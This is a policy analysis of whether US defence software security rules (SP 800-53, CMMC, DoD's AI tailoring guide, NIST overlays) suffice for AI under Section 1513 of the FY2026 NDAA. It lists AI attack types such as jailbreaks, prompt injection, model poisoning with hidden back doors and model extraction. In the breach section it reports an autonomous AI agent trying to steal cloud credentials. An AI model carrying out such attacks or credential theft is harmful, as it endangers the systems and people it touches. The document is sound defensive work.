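# Security requirements for US defence software and highly capable AI: what can be shared and what must be specific to AI

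## What the law asks for and how defence software is secured today

The US Defense Department buys artificial intelligence from commercial firms and runs it alongside ordinary software, for which it has long had security rules. In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to write security requirements for the AI it buys. The order is Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Clause (a)(5)(C) of that section raises the question of how many of the existing software rules can also apply to AI.

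The law's extra-strict security requirements are meant to stop the most capable attackers. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), these requirements must, where feasible, be "designed generally for all software systems of the Department of Defense". As an exception, they may also contain components made specifically for "highly capable" AI systems.

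Under the law, the department should first work out what any defence system needs against a very skilled attacker, write that down once, and keep AI-only rules for whatever remains. It "shall" design the requirements to apply generally "to the extent feasible", so it can depart from that duty where it cannot be met, and it "may" include components specific to AI. Congress did not define "feasible", "components" or "highly capable", and it did not require the department to impose the strict rules on all software. The department can word a rule so that any system could follow it, but apply it only to the few systems that justify the expense.

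### The provisions around the clause

The strictest requirements come from two subparagraphs. Subparagraph (a)(5)(A) requires the department to give priority to the most capable AI systems, the ones likely to interest attackers most, based on risk assessments and threat reports. Under (a)(5)(B), it must impose requirements on contractors that reduce the risk from those attackers, and the top tier must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems. These are a legal category with its own stricter rules, covering government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work, but not payroll and other routine business software. "Similar" could mean the same controls or different controls that would hold off the same attacker. Congress did not specify which, and the two readings would lead to quite different requirements.

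The extra requirements bind contractors, who use their own buildings and networks, but clause (a)(5)(C) requires the department to design them for *its* software systems. The department secures its own systems and its contractors' systems under separate rules, so a drafter who takes the clause literally has to reconcile the two sets of rules.

Paragraph (a)(4) supports the preference for general rules. As far as feasible, the department must draw on existing reference documents, including the Special Publication 800 series from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes security standards for civilian government. It must also build the framework as an extension of programmes it already runs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), written for clients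 by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the section directs the department to incorporate the framework into CMMC. The text is a little looser, because it gives CMMC as one example of a framework to extend and requires both steps only as far as feasible.

Subsection (b) makes the framework binding on firms. It requires the department to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the rulebook for defence contracts, or take similar action. The resulting contract rules must, as far as practicable, be "narrowly tailored" to the particular AI technologies a firm handles. The department must also calibrate the rules to whether the firm develops, deploys, stores or hosts those technologies.

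The section's aims are in tension here, because a requirement for all software must be worded broadly enough to fit a personnel database, a radar and a language model, while a narrowly tailored requirement specifies what it protects. To prevent theft, for example, a general rule might require contractors to encrypt sensitive files and restrict who can open them. A tailored rule might limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

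The department could meet both duties, up to a point, by writing every requirement in general terms and tailoring only its application. A firm that hosts a model would then be responsible for servers and door locks, and a firm that trains one would be responsible for the training data as well. Under this approach, (a)(5)(C) governs how the rules are worded and (b)(2) governs who must meet them. This seems the most natural way to give effect to both provisions. But it fails where the common wording is too vague for a contractor to know what to do or an assessor to know what to check, and Congress did not say which duty takes priority in that case.

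Under (b)(3) the department must weigh the harm of slowing AI development and deployment against the security gained, and must design the requirements so that it can openly compare competing ones. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the Act's AI provisions, suspect the department will favour speed. They point to a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, sees less conflict between speed and security, because Hegseth has also made secure use part of the department's definition of responsible AI. Both views may be right, since an official can want secure AI and still reject a particular control as too slow, and (b)(3) gives a lawful reason to do so.

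### Who and what the section covers

Section 1513 applies to any firm whose contract or other agreement with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting AI that the department has acquired. This includes a cloud company that only runs someone else's model. It probably does not include a contractor whose staff only use an AI product at work, unless the contract also gives the contractor one of those four tasks. The section does not cover models that the department has not acquired, however capable they are.

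The list of what firms must protect is wider than the finished product. It includes:

- source code;
- the model's numerical parameters, including its weights;
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system;
- the data used in development;
- the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy.

Source code and evaluation software are familiar to security officers. Much of ordinary file security also applies to training data and weights, but an attacker can corrupt these files in ways that change a system's behaviour without altering any code. The framework's required topics include data poisoning (planting bad examples in training data) and adversarial tampering, along with insider threats, counterfeit parts, theft, staff training, monitoring and incident reporting.

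### Where the clause came from, and what the department has published

The framework began in the Senate. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary of the bill that the committee approved by 26 votes to 1 in July 2025, lists a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI that the department procures. By October the provision was Section 1627 of the Senate bill, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), which also lists a separate Senate provision, Section 1621, for a public-private partnership to protect "highly capable AI systems". The enacted Section 1513 uses that phrase and also requires consultation through a public-private partnership. The wording suggests that negotiators may have merged one provision into the other.

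The origin of the preference for general design is harder to establish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* records that the advocacy group lobbied directly for Section 1513, but neither its account nor the Senate committee's summary mentions the clause. The House and Senate committees settled the final text in what Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, a law firm's review, calls an "informal conference", and they bargained over particular words in private. The clause does suit the rest of the Act. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists among the Act's achievements harmonizing the cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts to reduce the burden on industry. A second rulebook, only for AI, would have worked against that aim. President Trump signed the Act on 18 December 2025, after the House passed it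 by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* records.

The House bill contained a provision on AI security inside the department, and a House Armed Services Committee list gives it the same title as the enacted Section 1512. Biometric Update's *Congress charts diverging paths on AI in FY 2026 defense bills* reported, while both bills were in draft, that the Senate tied AI to wider cybersecurity and procurement reform, whereas the House was more prescriptive about internal governance.

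Both approaches survived, which is why the Act has two AI security provisions side by side. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), orders a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days of enactment. It has no preference for general design. The policy must deal with threats "specific to artificial intelligence and machine learning", among them:

- malicious code hidden in the file that stores a model;
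- tampering with the model itself;
- model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions;
- prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

Congress plainly thought that some threats to AI need specific attention, but not every threat listed in Section 1512 necessarily needs its own requirement. General controls may be enough to stop some of them. For example, checking that a file has not changed since its owner approved it detects tampering with a model as well as with a program.

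Section 1512 also required a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report has to identify gaps in existing measures, so it would be the most direct official evidence of how much of AI security the general rules already cover. Congress set no deadline for the Section 1513 framework and asked only for an update on its implementation within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, notes that this deadline has passed but not whether the department met it.

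As of early December 2026, none of the framework, the June update and the August report appears to be public. That is weak evidence of delay, because the law requires the department to send the update and the report to congressional committees but not to publish them. Still, a long wait for the framework would not be surprising. Crowell & Moring's attorneys point out that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and took years to come into effect. Meanwhile, the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the act for fiscal 2027 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

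### How the department secures its own systems

Any shared requirement will have to fit the process that the department already uses, which starts with a catalogue of security requirements called controls. The catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and control enhancements in twenty families, ranging from access control to supply-chain risk. Many controls include values for the organization to set. For example, the control on failed log-ons requires a system to limit consecutive wrong attempts within a period, but the organization chooses the number of attempts and the length of the period.

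No system needs the whole catalogue. Officials choose a baseline, the set of controls that every system of a given sensitivity must meet before any adjustment. Civilian agencies rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three ratings decides the baseline for the whole system. The Defense Department instead follows Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253), an interagency body. It keeps the three ratings separate, which gives 27 possible combinations, and each rating brings in its own controls. If the theft or alteration of a model would do grave damage, but its users could do without it for a week, the model might rate high for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability. Its owner would then not have to meet the most expensive backup requirements.

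The department uses CNSSI 1253 for all its systems, including those that are not national security systems. This matters for the "similar to" standard in Section 1513 because the department already selects controls for a payroll system and a command system from the same catalogue by the same method. The two systems differ in their ratings and in what officials add afterwards.

Some of those additions come from overlays, which are published sets of adjusted or extra controls added to the baseline for one kind of system. Overlays already exist for space platforms and for systems that hold classified information. The existing method can therefore handle special cases without a new rulebook, at least where someone can write them as controls.

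Besides meeting the controls, a system needs an authorization to operate before it goes into service. The owner implements the controls, assessors test them and record what falls short, and a named official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The authorization usually lasts no more than three years, and the owner has to monitor the system in the meantime and report significant changes. In September 2025 the department announced a faster successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to rely more on automation and continuous monitoring. Section 1521 of the Act also calls for mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). AI makes the timing harder. *Six Questions Every DOD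 AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns managers that they need approval for every network a system touches, and that models need constant retraining and redeployment to keep performing well.

### How the department checks contractors

A contractor's own network usually falls under a shorter document, NIST Special Publication 800-171. The revision that CMMC uses has 110 requirements. NIST derived them from the moderate baseline of the larger catalogue, keeping mainly those that protect the confidentiality of "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is sensitive but not classified. Under CMMC, either the firm or an outside assessor checks compliance, depending on the contract. At the highest level, government assessors check 24 further requirements aimed at more sophisticated attackers. The department suspended CMMC's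 second phase in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

SP 800-171 has limited value for AI for two reasons. First, it aims to keep information from leaking, whereas Section 1513 also covers tampering. Many of the same controls hinder both, but the 110 requirements were not chosen to protect a model from being corrupted. Second, it protects controlled unclassified information, which is information that the government holds, or that a firm creates or holds on the government's behalf. If a company trained a commercial model with its own money before it had any defence contract, the model's weights would not normally qualify. The company could then pass a CMMC assessment on a network that does not contain the weights. To cover what Section 1513 covers, an "extension" of CMMC would have to change which assets the scheme protects as well as add requirements.

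### Three degrees of sharing

A requirement can be common to AI and other software to a greater or lesser degree. The rest of the discussion distinguishes three.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared requirement | The text, parameters and method of checking are the same for AI and for other software | Administrators must log on with a second proof of identity besides a password |
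| Tailored requirement | The control is the same, but its parameters, explanation or wording are adjusted for AI | The inventory of a system's components must also list each model, its version and the data that trained it |
| AI-specific component | The requirement, or part of it, applies only because the system contains a trained model | Before release, testers must attempt prompt injection against the model |

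The method of checking belongs in the definition because a control's wording alone can mislead. For example, a control that tells developers to test a system for flaws before deployment applies equally well to a language model and a payroll program, so a drafter could report it as fully shared. The payroll team might satisfy an assessor with a scan for known bugs in the code, but the same scan of the language model's software would not detect poisoned training data. The assessor would need a separate explanation of what a passing result looks like for the model, so the control counts as tailored even though its wording is unchanged.

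## The view that general software rules are enough

Supporters of this view hold that a trained model is a kind of software, and that the department should protect it with the same rules as any other software of equal value. They argue that attackers usually reach AI systems through ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen credentials, careless settings and unpatched code libraries. They also argue that most controls state an outcome, so they apply to models even when they don't mention them. In their view, one set of rules takes less work to learn, assess and reuse than two, and a stricter general rule also protects the other software that skilled attackers want.

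### Who holds this view

An early statement of this view came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that advises US organizations on cyber defence. In August 2023, two of its staff, Lai and Spring, called AI "a type of software system" in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wanted AI developers to adopt practices that other developers already followed, such as giving each known flaw a standard identifier and listing models and their data in a product's inventory of components. Two months later, CISA (2023) and its foreign partners extended their guidance on secure design to the makers of AI systems and models.

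Cyber agencies have taken the same position on AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them take actions. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organizations to manage AI security within their existing frameworks and not as a separate discipline. The agencies reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, and so face many of the same threats as other systems. Their advice carries some weight for Section 1513 because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. But the agencies also ask for AI-specific practices and tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests that they do not think ordinary controls are enough.

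Much of industry holds a similar view. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 comments that NIST received in March 2026 on the security of agents. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. BSA (2026), a trade group for software companies, asked for traditional defences to be modernized but not replaced. Yet almost all the firms that opposed a new regime, including Amazon and Microsoft, considered the present rules insufficient and wanted NIST to add overlays or similar documents for agents.

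The consultants Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne (2025), in *CISO Edge*, written for the research firm Gartner, come closer to saying that general software rules are enough. They argue that most AI cybersecurity risks do not need new controls, and that security chiefs should keep AI-specific controls to a minimum. The claim that AI is software does not settle whether general rules are enough, because people also use it to argue for AI-specific documents. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI profile for NIST CSF would help risk management pros* cites a "broad consensus that AI is software" as a reason for NIST to adapt its general cybersecurity framework to AI.

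At a NIST workshop in January 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, a computer scientist at the agency, summed up the long-standing view by describing AI systems as "fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. People who accept that description can still disagree about how much AI systems differ from other software.

### How attackers get in

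Several breaches in the second half of 2026 bear on the claim that attackers use ordinary weaknesses. Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two in October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the first, a well-known criminal group took billing data and "secrets", the keys and tokens that people and programs use to log in. Greig does not report how the group got in. In the second, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. A day later they used that provider to reach the machines, run their own program and take more customer data. A payroll company that rented machines from the same provider could have lost its data in the same way.

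Credentials were the target in other cases as well:

- An autonomous AI agent tried to obtain cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).
- A breach at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, may have exposed keys that 1.4% of its users held for AI providers' services, as The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reported.
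- Google's incident responders investigated several cases in 2026 in which criminals hijacked a company's access to language models, mostly by stealing tokens or credentials. Greig reports that the fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day.

Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique links and credentials as bait. Each link or credential was sent to only one place, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports Dragos's finding that attackers had been inside three companies that run models for others, without those companies' knowledge. In the largest breach, the attacker had copied even requests that the company rejected before any model ran, so the theft took place where traffic first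 arrived, outside the software that runs the model. The bait could not show how the attacker had broken in.

Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on an online marketplace offered cheap access to models and recorded what customers sent. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links planted in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including many that the sender had marked not to be stored. This is the familiar risk of trusting a supplier with sensitive data, and the general catalogue already has controls for it.

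Research on AI software also supports this view. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists common problems in the programs that surround a model, including servers that answer requests without checking who sent them, settings files that expose keys to anyone on the web, and code libraries that an attacker has altered. It concludes that "none of these is exotic". *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems that developers reported in AI projects, classed 945 of them as ordinary system and software issues. Of these, 229 concerned the execution of code and 182 deployment and infrastructure. But the total overstates how many problems an attacker could exploit, because the most frequent kind was incompatibility between files, frameworks or libraries, which often just makes a program crash.

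This evidence shows that AI companies have ordinary weaknesses and that attackers exploit them. It is weaker evidence that *most* attacks work this way. Victims tend to notice stolen keys because someone runs up a bill with them, whereas a poisoned model might go unnoticed for years. Many of the known attackers were also after money. Section 1513 reserves its strictest rules for the highly capable AI systems likely to interest attackers most. Such systems can draw very skilled attackers, who will use a stolen password if they can get one but can otherwise try something harder.

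Lai and Spring argue that AI-specific problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure. An attacker who wants a model to give wrong answers could craft an input that fools it, or could break into the server and change the model's output directly. The second method works against any software, so protecting the model's inputs achieves little while the server is vulnerable.

That is good advice about what to fix first, but it is a weaker argument for general rules at the top tier. The department will have secured the servers and networks of those systems most thoroughly, so Lai and Spring's condition is met and the AI-specific problems become important. They accept that such problems will remain after ordinary security work, and give the example of an image altered so that security-camera software overlooks an object. Flaws of that kind lie in the model's learned behaviour,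 so ordinary measures such as a correct password policy don't fix them.

### Whether existing controls already cover models

The second reason for general rules is that NIST writes controls that apply to AI without mentioning it. One control in SP 800-53 requires organizations to protect stored information, and a file of model weights is stored information. Another requires them to detect unauthorized changes to software and information, which includes changes to a model.

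Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* tests this idea against 243 clauses on securing AI services from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. For each clause, the mapping names the relevant SP 800-53 controls and estimates how much of the clause they cover, with an average of 74.4%.

| Coverage by SP 800-53 | Score | Clauses | Share of clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85–100% | 37 | 15% |
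| Substantial | 65–84% | 161 | 66% |
| Partial | 40–64% | 43 | 18% |
| Weak | 1–39% | 2 | 1% |

Supporters of general rules can fairly point out that the existing catalogue has something relevant to every clause, and at least substantial coverage of four out of five. But Open Security Architecture calls the scores an "informed estimate" and warns readers not to treat them as compliance findings. There are also several reasons not to conclude from the average that general rules handle three quarters of AI security.

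The list covers much more than AI. It has clauses on clean desks, network cabling, synchronized clocks and automatic screen locks, which SP 800-53 covers well. This partly supports the general view, since an AI service needs all of those things. But the average gives a screen lock the same weight as a defence against data poisoning. Only 13 of the 243 clauses belong to the section on model security. If all 13 had scored zero instead of the average, the overall figure would have fallen by only about four percentage points. A severe gap in the part that matters most could therefore have little effect on the total.

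The explanations beside the scores also mix two kinds of gap. For screen locks, the stated gap is that the AI list extends the rule to workstations with access to models and training data. The control itself is the same, so a drafter could share it unchanged. For penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points, the gap is that the AI list also requires tests with deceptive inputs and attempts to reconstruct the model. Those tests need different methods and skills, so the control would need tailoring. Other gaps, concerning bias, ethics committees and fairness, lower the score but have little to do with keeping attackers out.

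The mapping is least reliable for the clauses most specific to AI, because several explanations do not match their titles. For example, the entry titled "Data Poisoning Prevention & Detection" discusses synthetic data, and the one titled "Guardrails" discusses threat intelligence. The scores for those clauses may measure coverage of some other requirement.

Malcolm Harkins, a security executive, charted how well existing tools, including code analysis and scans for malware and known flaws, handle threats to AI. He used green for tools that were sufficient, and according to the security vendor ReversingLabs, the chart had no green at all. This result is very different from Open Security Architecture's but does not directly contradict it, since Harkins rated particular tools against particular threats, while Open Security Architecture compared two lists of requirements. A control that requires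 an organization to test its software can cover a clause on paper even if no tool on the market can do that testing adequately. The defence drafter needs to know both whether a suitable control exists and whether anyone can meet it for a model.

### One rule set for everything valuable

The cost argument is that a contractor with one set of requirements can train its staff once, keep one set of records and show the same evidence to every assessor. Walls and colleagues accept that a separate AI security programme can help a company set up its first controls, but argue that it then hinders both security and efficiency.

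Small firms would probably gain most from a single set of rules because, as Wallsten and Lam note, compliance costs weigh more heavily on them. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Lam do not see this as a major problem yet. They worry more that NIST will give one company a lasting advantage by choosing its technical design, for example for how an agent proves its identity. A general rule reduces this risk because it can require every program on a network to have an identity that others can verify, without specifying the technology.

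The saving disappears, however, if each AI contractor must work out what a generally worded rule means for a model and then persuade an assessor to agree. A few pages of official explanation would cost everyone less. The Defense Department seems to recognize this, since it has published a guide to tailoring controls for AI.

The last reason is that general rules also protect the department's other software. An attacker skilled enough to steal a leading model would also want the source code for a missile's guidance system, or the digital keys a manufacturer uses to sign its software updates. A rule requiring two people to approve any bulk copying of the department's most sensitive files would protect all three. If the rule applied only to AI, the signing keys would be easier to steal, and the thief could use them to install altered software on the servers that hold the model. The Australian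 Signals Directorate and its partners make the related point that information flows constantly between AI and other systems, so organizations struggle to separate the risks to one from the risks to the other.

This is a strong argument for wording a rule generally whenever AI and other software face the same threat, but it does not show that they always do. *Agent Security RFI*, comments to NIST from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that access control and secure inputs are old concerns, but argues that agents add new ones because they interpret what they read and choose their own actions.

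### What CMMC leaves out

General controls, however good, protect a model only if they apply to the computers that hold it. This is a particular problem with CMMC. According to the DoD's chief information officer, CMMC exists to protect controlled unclassified information and federal contract information. Controlled unclassified information normally excludes privately funded weights. Federal contract information is non-public information that the government provides, or that a firm generates for it, under a contract, so weights that existed before the contract would normally fall outside it too.

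Whether a service falls within CMMC's scope depends on the information it handles. AI4RA's *AI and Federal Data Management*, guidance from a project at the University of Idaho, explains that the department classes cloud-based AI services as external service providers. They are in scope when they store, process or transmit either kind of protected information. If a contractor's engineers paste controlled drawings into a commercial model, the service that runs the model is in scope because it processes those drawings.

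Security measures on that service would also make the copy of the weights there harder to steal. But the developer may keep the same weights on the machines that trained the model and in a backup archive. Those machines can stay outside the scope of the requirements if they never receive the drawings and are properly separated from the ones that do. A thief needs only one copy and would look for the least protected one.

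The objection is therefore correct about CMMC as it stands, but it concerns the scheme's scope, which the department can change without writing any AI-specific controls. Section 1513 already provides the necessary definition, because it includes weights among the things that firms must protect. The department could add weights to the information that CMMC covers and leave the requirements almost unchanged. For example, SP 800-171 requires contractors to protect the confidentiality of controlled unclassified information in storage. A revised version could say "controlled unclassified information and other designated assets". AI would appear only in the list of designated assets, perhaps beside privately funded chip designs and the signing keys for military software.

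Even with a wider scope, the department would still have to add protection against tampering, though it could take general controls for that from SP 800-53. Commercial resistance may be harder to overcome, because a developer would have to let assessors examine the network on which it trains models for all its customers, most of whom have nothing to do with defence. Some developers might prefer to give up the contract, which would delay AI deployment, and Section 1513 requires the department to weigh such delays against the security it would gain.

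## The view that general rules need an AI overlay

People who take the middle position want to keep the general catalogue as the common base and have an official body publish an AI overlay, so that each contractor doesn't have to work out alone what a control means for a model. The overlay would identify the most important controls, explain how to apply them to a trained model, and add controls missing from the usual baseline. Most of the resulting requirements would be tailored.

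NIST began writing such overlays in 2025. In webinar slides titled *New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) told organizations that the controls for AI would "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". According to NIST's project page, *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls from the general catalogue, modify them, add guidance on implementing them, and set their parameters. Selecting a control that the baseline lacks gives an organization a new duty, whereas guidance only explains an existing one.

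An overlay can be as strict or as lenient as its drafters choose. The SL5 standard, which is meant for the most capable systems, is also an overlay. The middle view is therefore mainly a claim about how to write the rules, and it is best judged by how well the old controls fit when applied to a model.

### The Defense Department's own guide

The department already has a document of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which selects controls from CNSSI 1253 for AI systems run by the department or by a contractor on its behalf. The guide is advisory, and organizations choose which of its controls are appropriate and feasible, but it does not exempt any system from assessment and authorization. Its second version appeared in July 2025, five months before Section 1513 became law, so it is not the department's response to that section.

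The guide splits an AI system into two layers. The infrastructure layer consists of the servers, networks and ordinary software that host a model, and it needs an authorization to operate. The model instead goes through a procedure called Assess Only, which the department uses for technology that is part of a system but not a system itself.

While the owner takes the infrastructure through the full authorization process, the model's developers and a security team select controls for the model and test it against them. They then add the evidence to the infrastructure's file. The evidence should show where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and what the scans and security tests found. An assessor reviews the whole file, and the authorizing official makes one decision about the complete system.

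This arrangement saves the most time when the model changes. Suppose an office uses a model on an authorized cloud service to summarize maintenance reports, and wants to replace the model with a newer one. The security team must assess the new model and add the evidence to the file, but DoD says the change will typically not require a new authorization. The official makes the final decision and should require one if the system's risk has changed.

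The assessment matters a lot here because a new model can change everything the system does without any change to the servers. DoD accepts that there is no single answer yet to how much evidence is enough, so two officials could reach different decisions about the same model. Officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. But performance and security are hard to separate in a trained model. If a model that identifies vehicles starts to miss one type of truck, the cause could be unusual weather or an attacker who poisoned the training data.

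The two layers also affect each other. After administrators fix a serious flaw in the infrastructure, data scientists have to retest the model in case the fix has changed how it runs. The split is useful for deciding who does what, but some risks involve both layers.

A more basic weakness for the purposes of Section 1513 is that the guide describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, and mentions weights only among the things to destroy when a system is retired. Many of its controls would still protect weights because they are stored files. But an office that followed the guide's description could list the algorithm and the data as assets and overlook the weights, which a thief would most want to copy.

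### Which controls the guide assigns to models

The guide's appendix lists existing controls for each stage of a system's life and marks each as a priority for the infrastructure, the model or both. The list for the design stage has 15 entries and is mostly about buying from trustworthy suppliers.

| Layer | Number | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure only | 3 | Risk assessment; supply-chain risk plan; testing and analysis of suppliers |
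| Model only | 6 | Privacy policy and procedures; supply-chain risk assessment; supply-chain controls; records of origin; checks that a component is genuine and unaltered; tamper resistance and detection |
| Both | 6 | Risk management strategy; definition of the mission; acquisition process; design information from the supplier; the supplier's development methods; supplier reviews |

All 15 come from the general catalogue, and 12 of them apply to models. Most of those assigned to the model alone concern where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Both questions make sense for a downloaded model, and buyers also ask them about other software, which supports the idea of a common base.

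The blanks in the list are harder to explain. Tamper resistance is a priority for the model but not for the infrastructure, even though the same part of the guide warns of attackers who compromise hardware before delivery. The privacy policy is also listed only for the model, although the servers would hold the same personal data.

The guide's revision history suggests a reason. The second version's main change was to add controls for assessing models under Assess Only. The infrastructure must already meet a full baseline, whatever the appendix marks, but a model has no baseline of its own, so the model column probably serves as a starting list for assessors. If so, a drafter should not read a blank in the infrastructure column as an exemption.

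Some of the entries in the model column are awkward in a different way. For both development and use, DoD assigns models the control that limits failed log-on attempts. A trained model is a large file of numbers with no accounts or passwords, so nobody logs on to it. An assessor could make sense of the entry in several ways:

- The control protects the accounts through which people reach the model. The server then does the work, and the model "inherits" the control, as the guide allows. This is reasonable, but the model's assessment adds nothing to the server's.
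- The model comes with its own web service, which has separate accounts. Here the entry is useful, because the server's log-on limit might not cover that service.
- The control means that the system should lock out a user who repeatedly tries to jailbreak the model. That might be a good safeguard, but it is a different one. A computer knows for certain that a password is wrong, whereas it has to guess whether an odd request is an attack.

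The first two readings keep the control's meaning and apply it in the right place. The third stretches the wording to cover a threat the control was not written to address. The guide does not specify which reading DoD intends, so two assessors could both record the control as met after checking different things.

The longest run of entries for models alone has the same problem. In the list for the development stage, DoD assigns the control on security engineering principles and all 33 of its sub-principles to models, and none of them to the infrastructure. One sub-principle, reduced complexity, requires designers to keep a system as simple and small as they can. A developer can follow it when writing the program around a model, but it gives little help with the model itself, because the model's billions of weights are produced by training rather than designed.

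A general control can therefore apply to an AI system without applying to the model inside it. An overlay needs to state which component each control protects and what an assessor should look for there. The guide identifies the protected components only roughly, by layer, and mostly leaves out what assessors should look for.

### NIST's overlay project

NIST's project examines the second question further. It was originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Three weeks later, NIST announced the project's new title in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). NIST did not alter its earlier documents.

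The renaming could affect which systems later overlays cover, because it calls for a legal definition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one. However, an executive order cannot amend a statute, so Section 1513 still applies to "artificial intelligence".

NIST's method starts from the agency's published list of attacks on machine learning. Its staff match each attack with controls in SP 800-53 that could hinder it, then identify the controls an organization should already have and tailor the selection to a particular use of AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev give the example of model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model so that it behaves wrongly or contains a hidden back door. They match it with least privilege, control of configuration changes, integrity checks, checks on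 inputs and supply-chain controls, among others.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of the first overlay, with draft text for 11 controls. The overlay covers predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, and its two examples are predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the draft explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
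| Least privilege | Yes | Training pipelines and monitoring tools have their own identities and reach only the data they need |
| Baseline configuration | Yes | The record of approved settings covers models, machine-learning libraries and data pipelines |
| Impact analysis | Yes | Staff check how a proposed change would affect the model's behaviour |
| Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scans cover machine-learning tools and model files |
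| Real-time monitoring | Yes | Tools look for attempts to poison or evade the model |
| Developers' threat modelling | No | Developers track weaknesses in the model, its data and its tools |
| Quality metrics | No | Organizations do not deploy a model that misses their targets |
| Reuse of threat information | No | Developers apply lessons from earlier predictive systems |
| Denial-of-service monitoring | No | Monitoring covers harmful data and uncontrolled retraining |
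| Preventing exfiltration | No | Tests check whether an attacker could extract training data |
| Detecting unauthorized commands | No | Input checks look for system commands hidden in data |

All 11 entries change the explanation of a control, but none changes the requirement. The entry for vulnerability scanning also changes a parameter. Under the change, the organization should scan when it deploys the system and after any significant change to the model, as well as at intervals it chooses.

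That result favours sharing, because NIST found nothing in these controls that it had to rewrite for AI. But six of the 11 controls are outside the moderate baseline, so an organization that adopts the overlay takes on requirements for its AI system that it would not otherwise have had. These six requirements are general, and the department could impose them in the same words on a missile program or a payroll system. A department system may already have some of them, since it starts from a CNSSI 1253 baseline rather than the civilian one.

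Leaving the requirements unchanged also has a drawback. In SP 800-53, the explanation of a control, which NIST calls the "discussion", helps people apply the control but does not add to what it requires. A contractor could scan its servers, ignore its model files and argue that it had met the control on scanning. To prevent that, the department would have to make the new explanations binding in its contracts, because NIST describes the overlays as a voluntary starting point.

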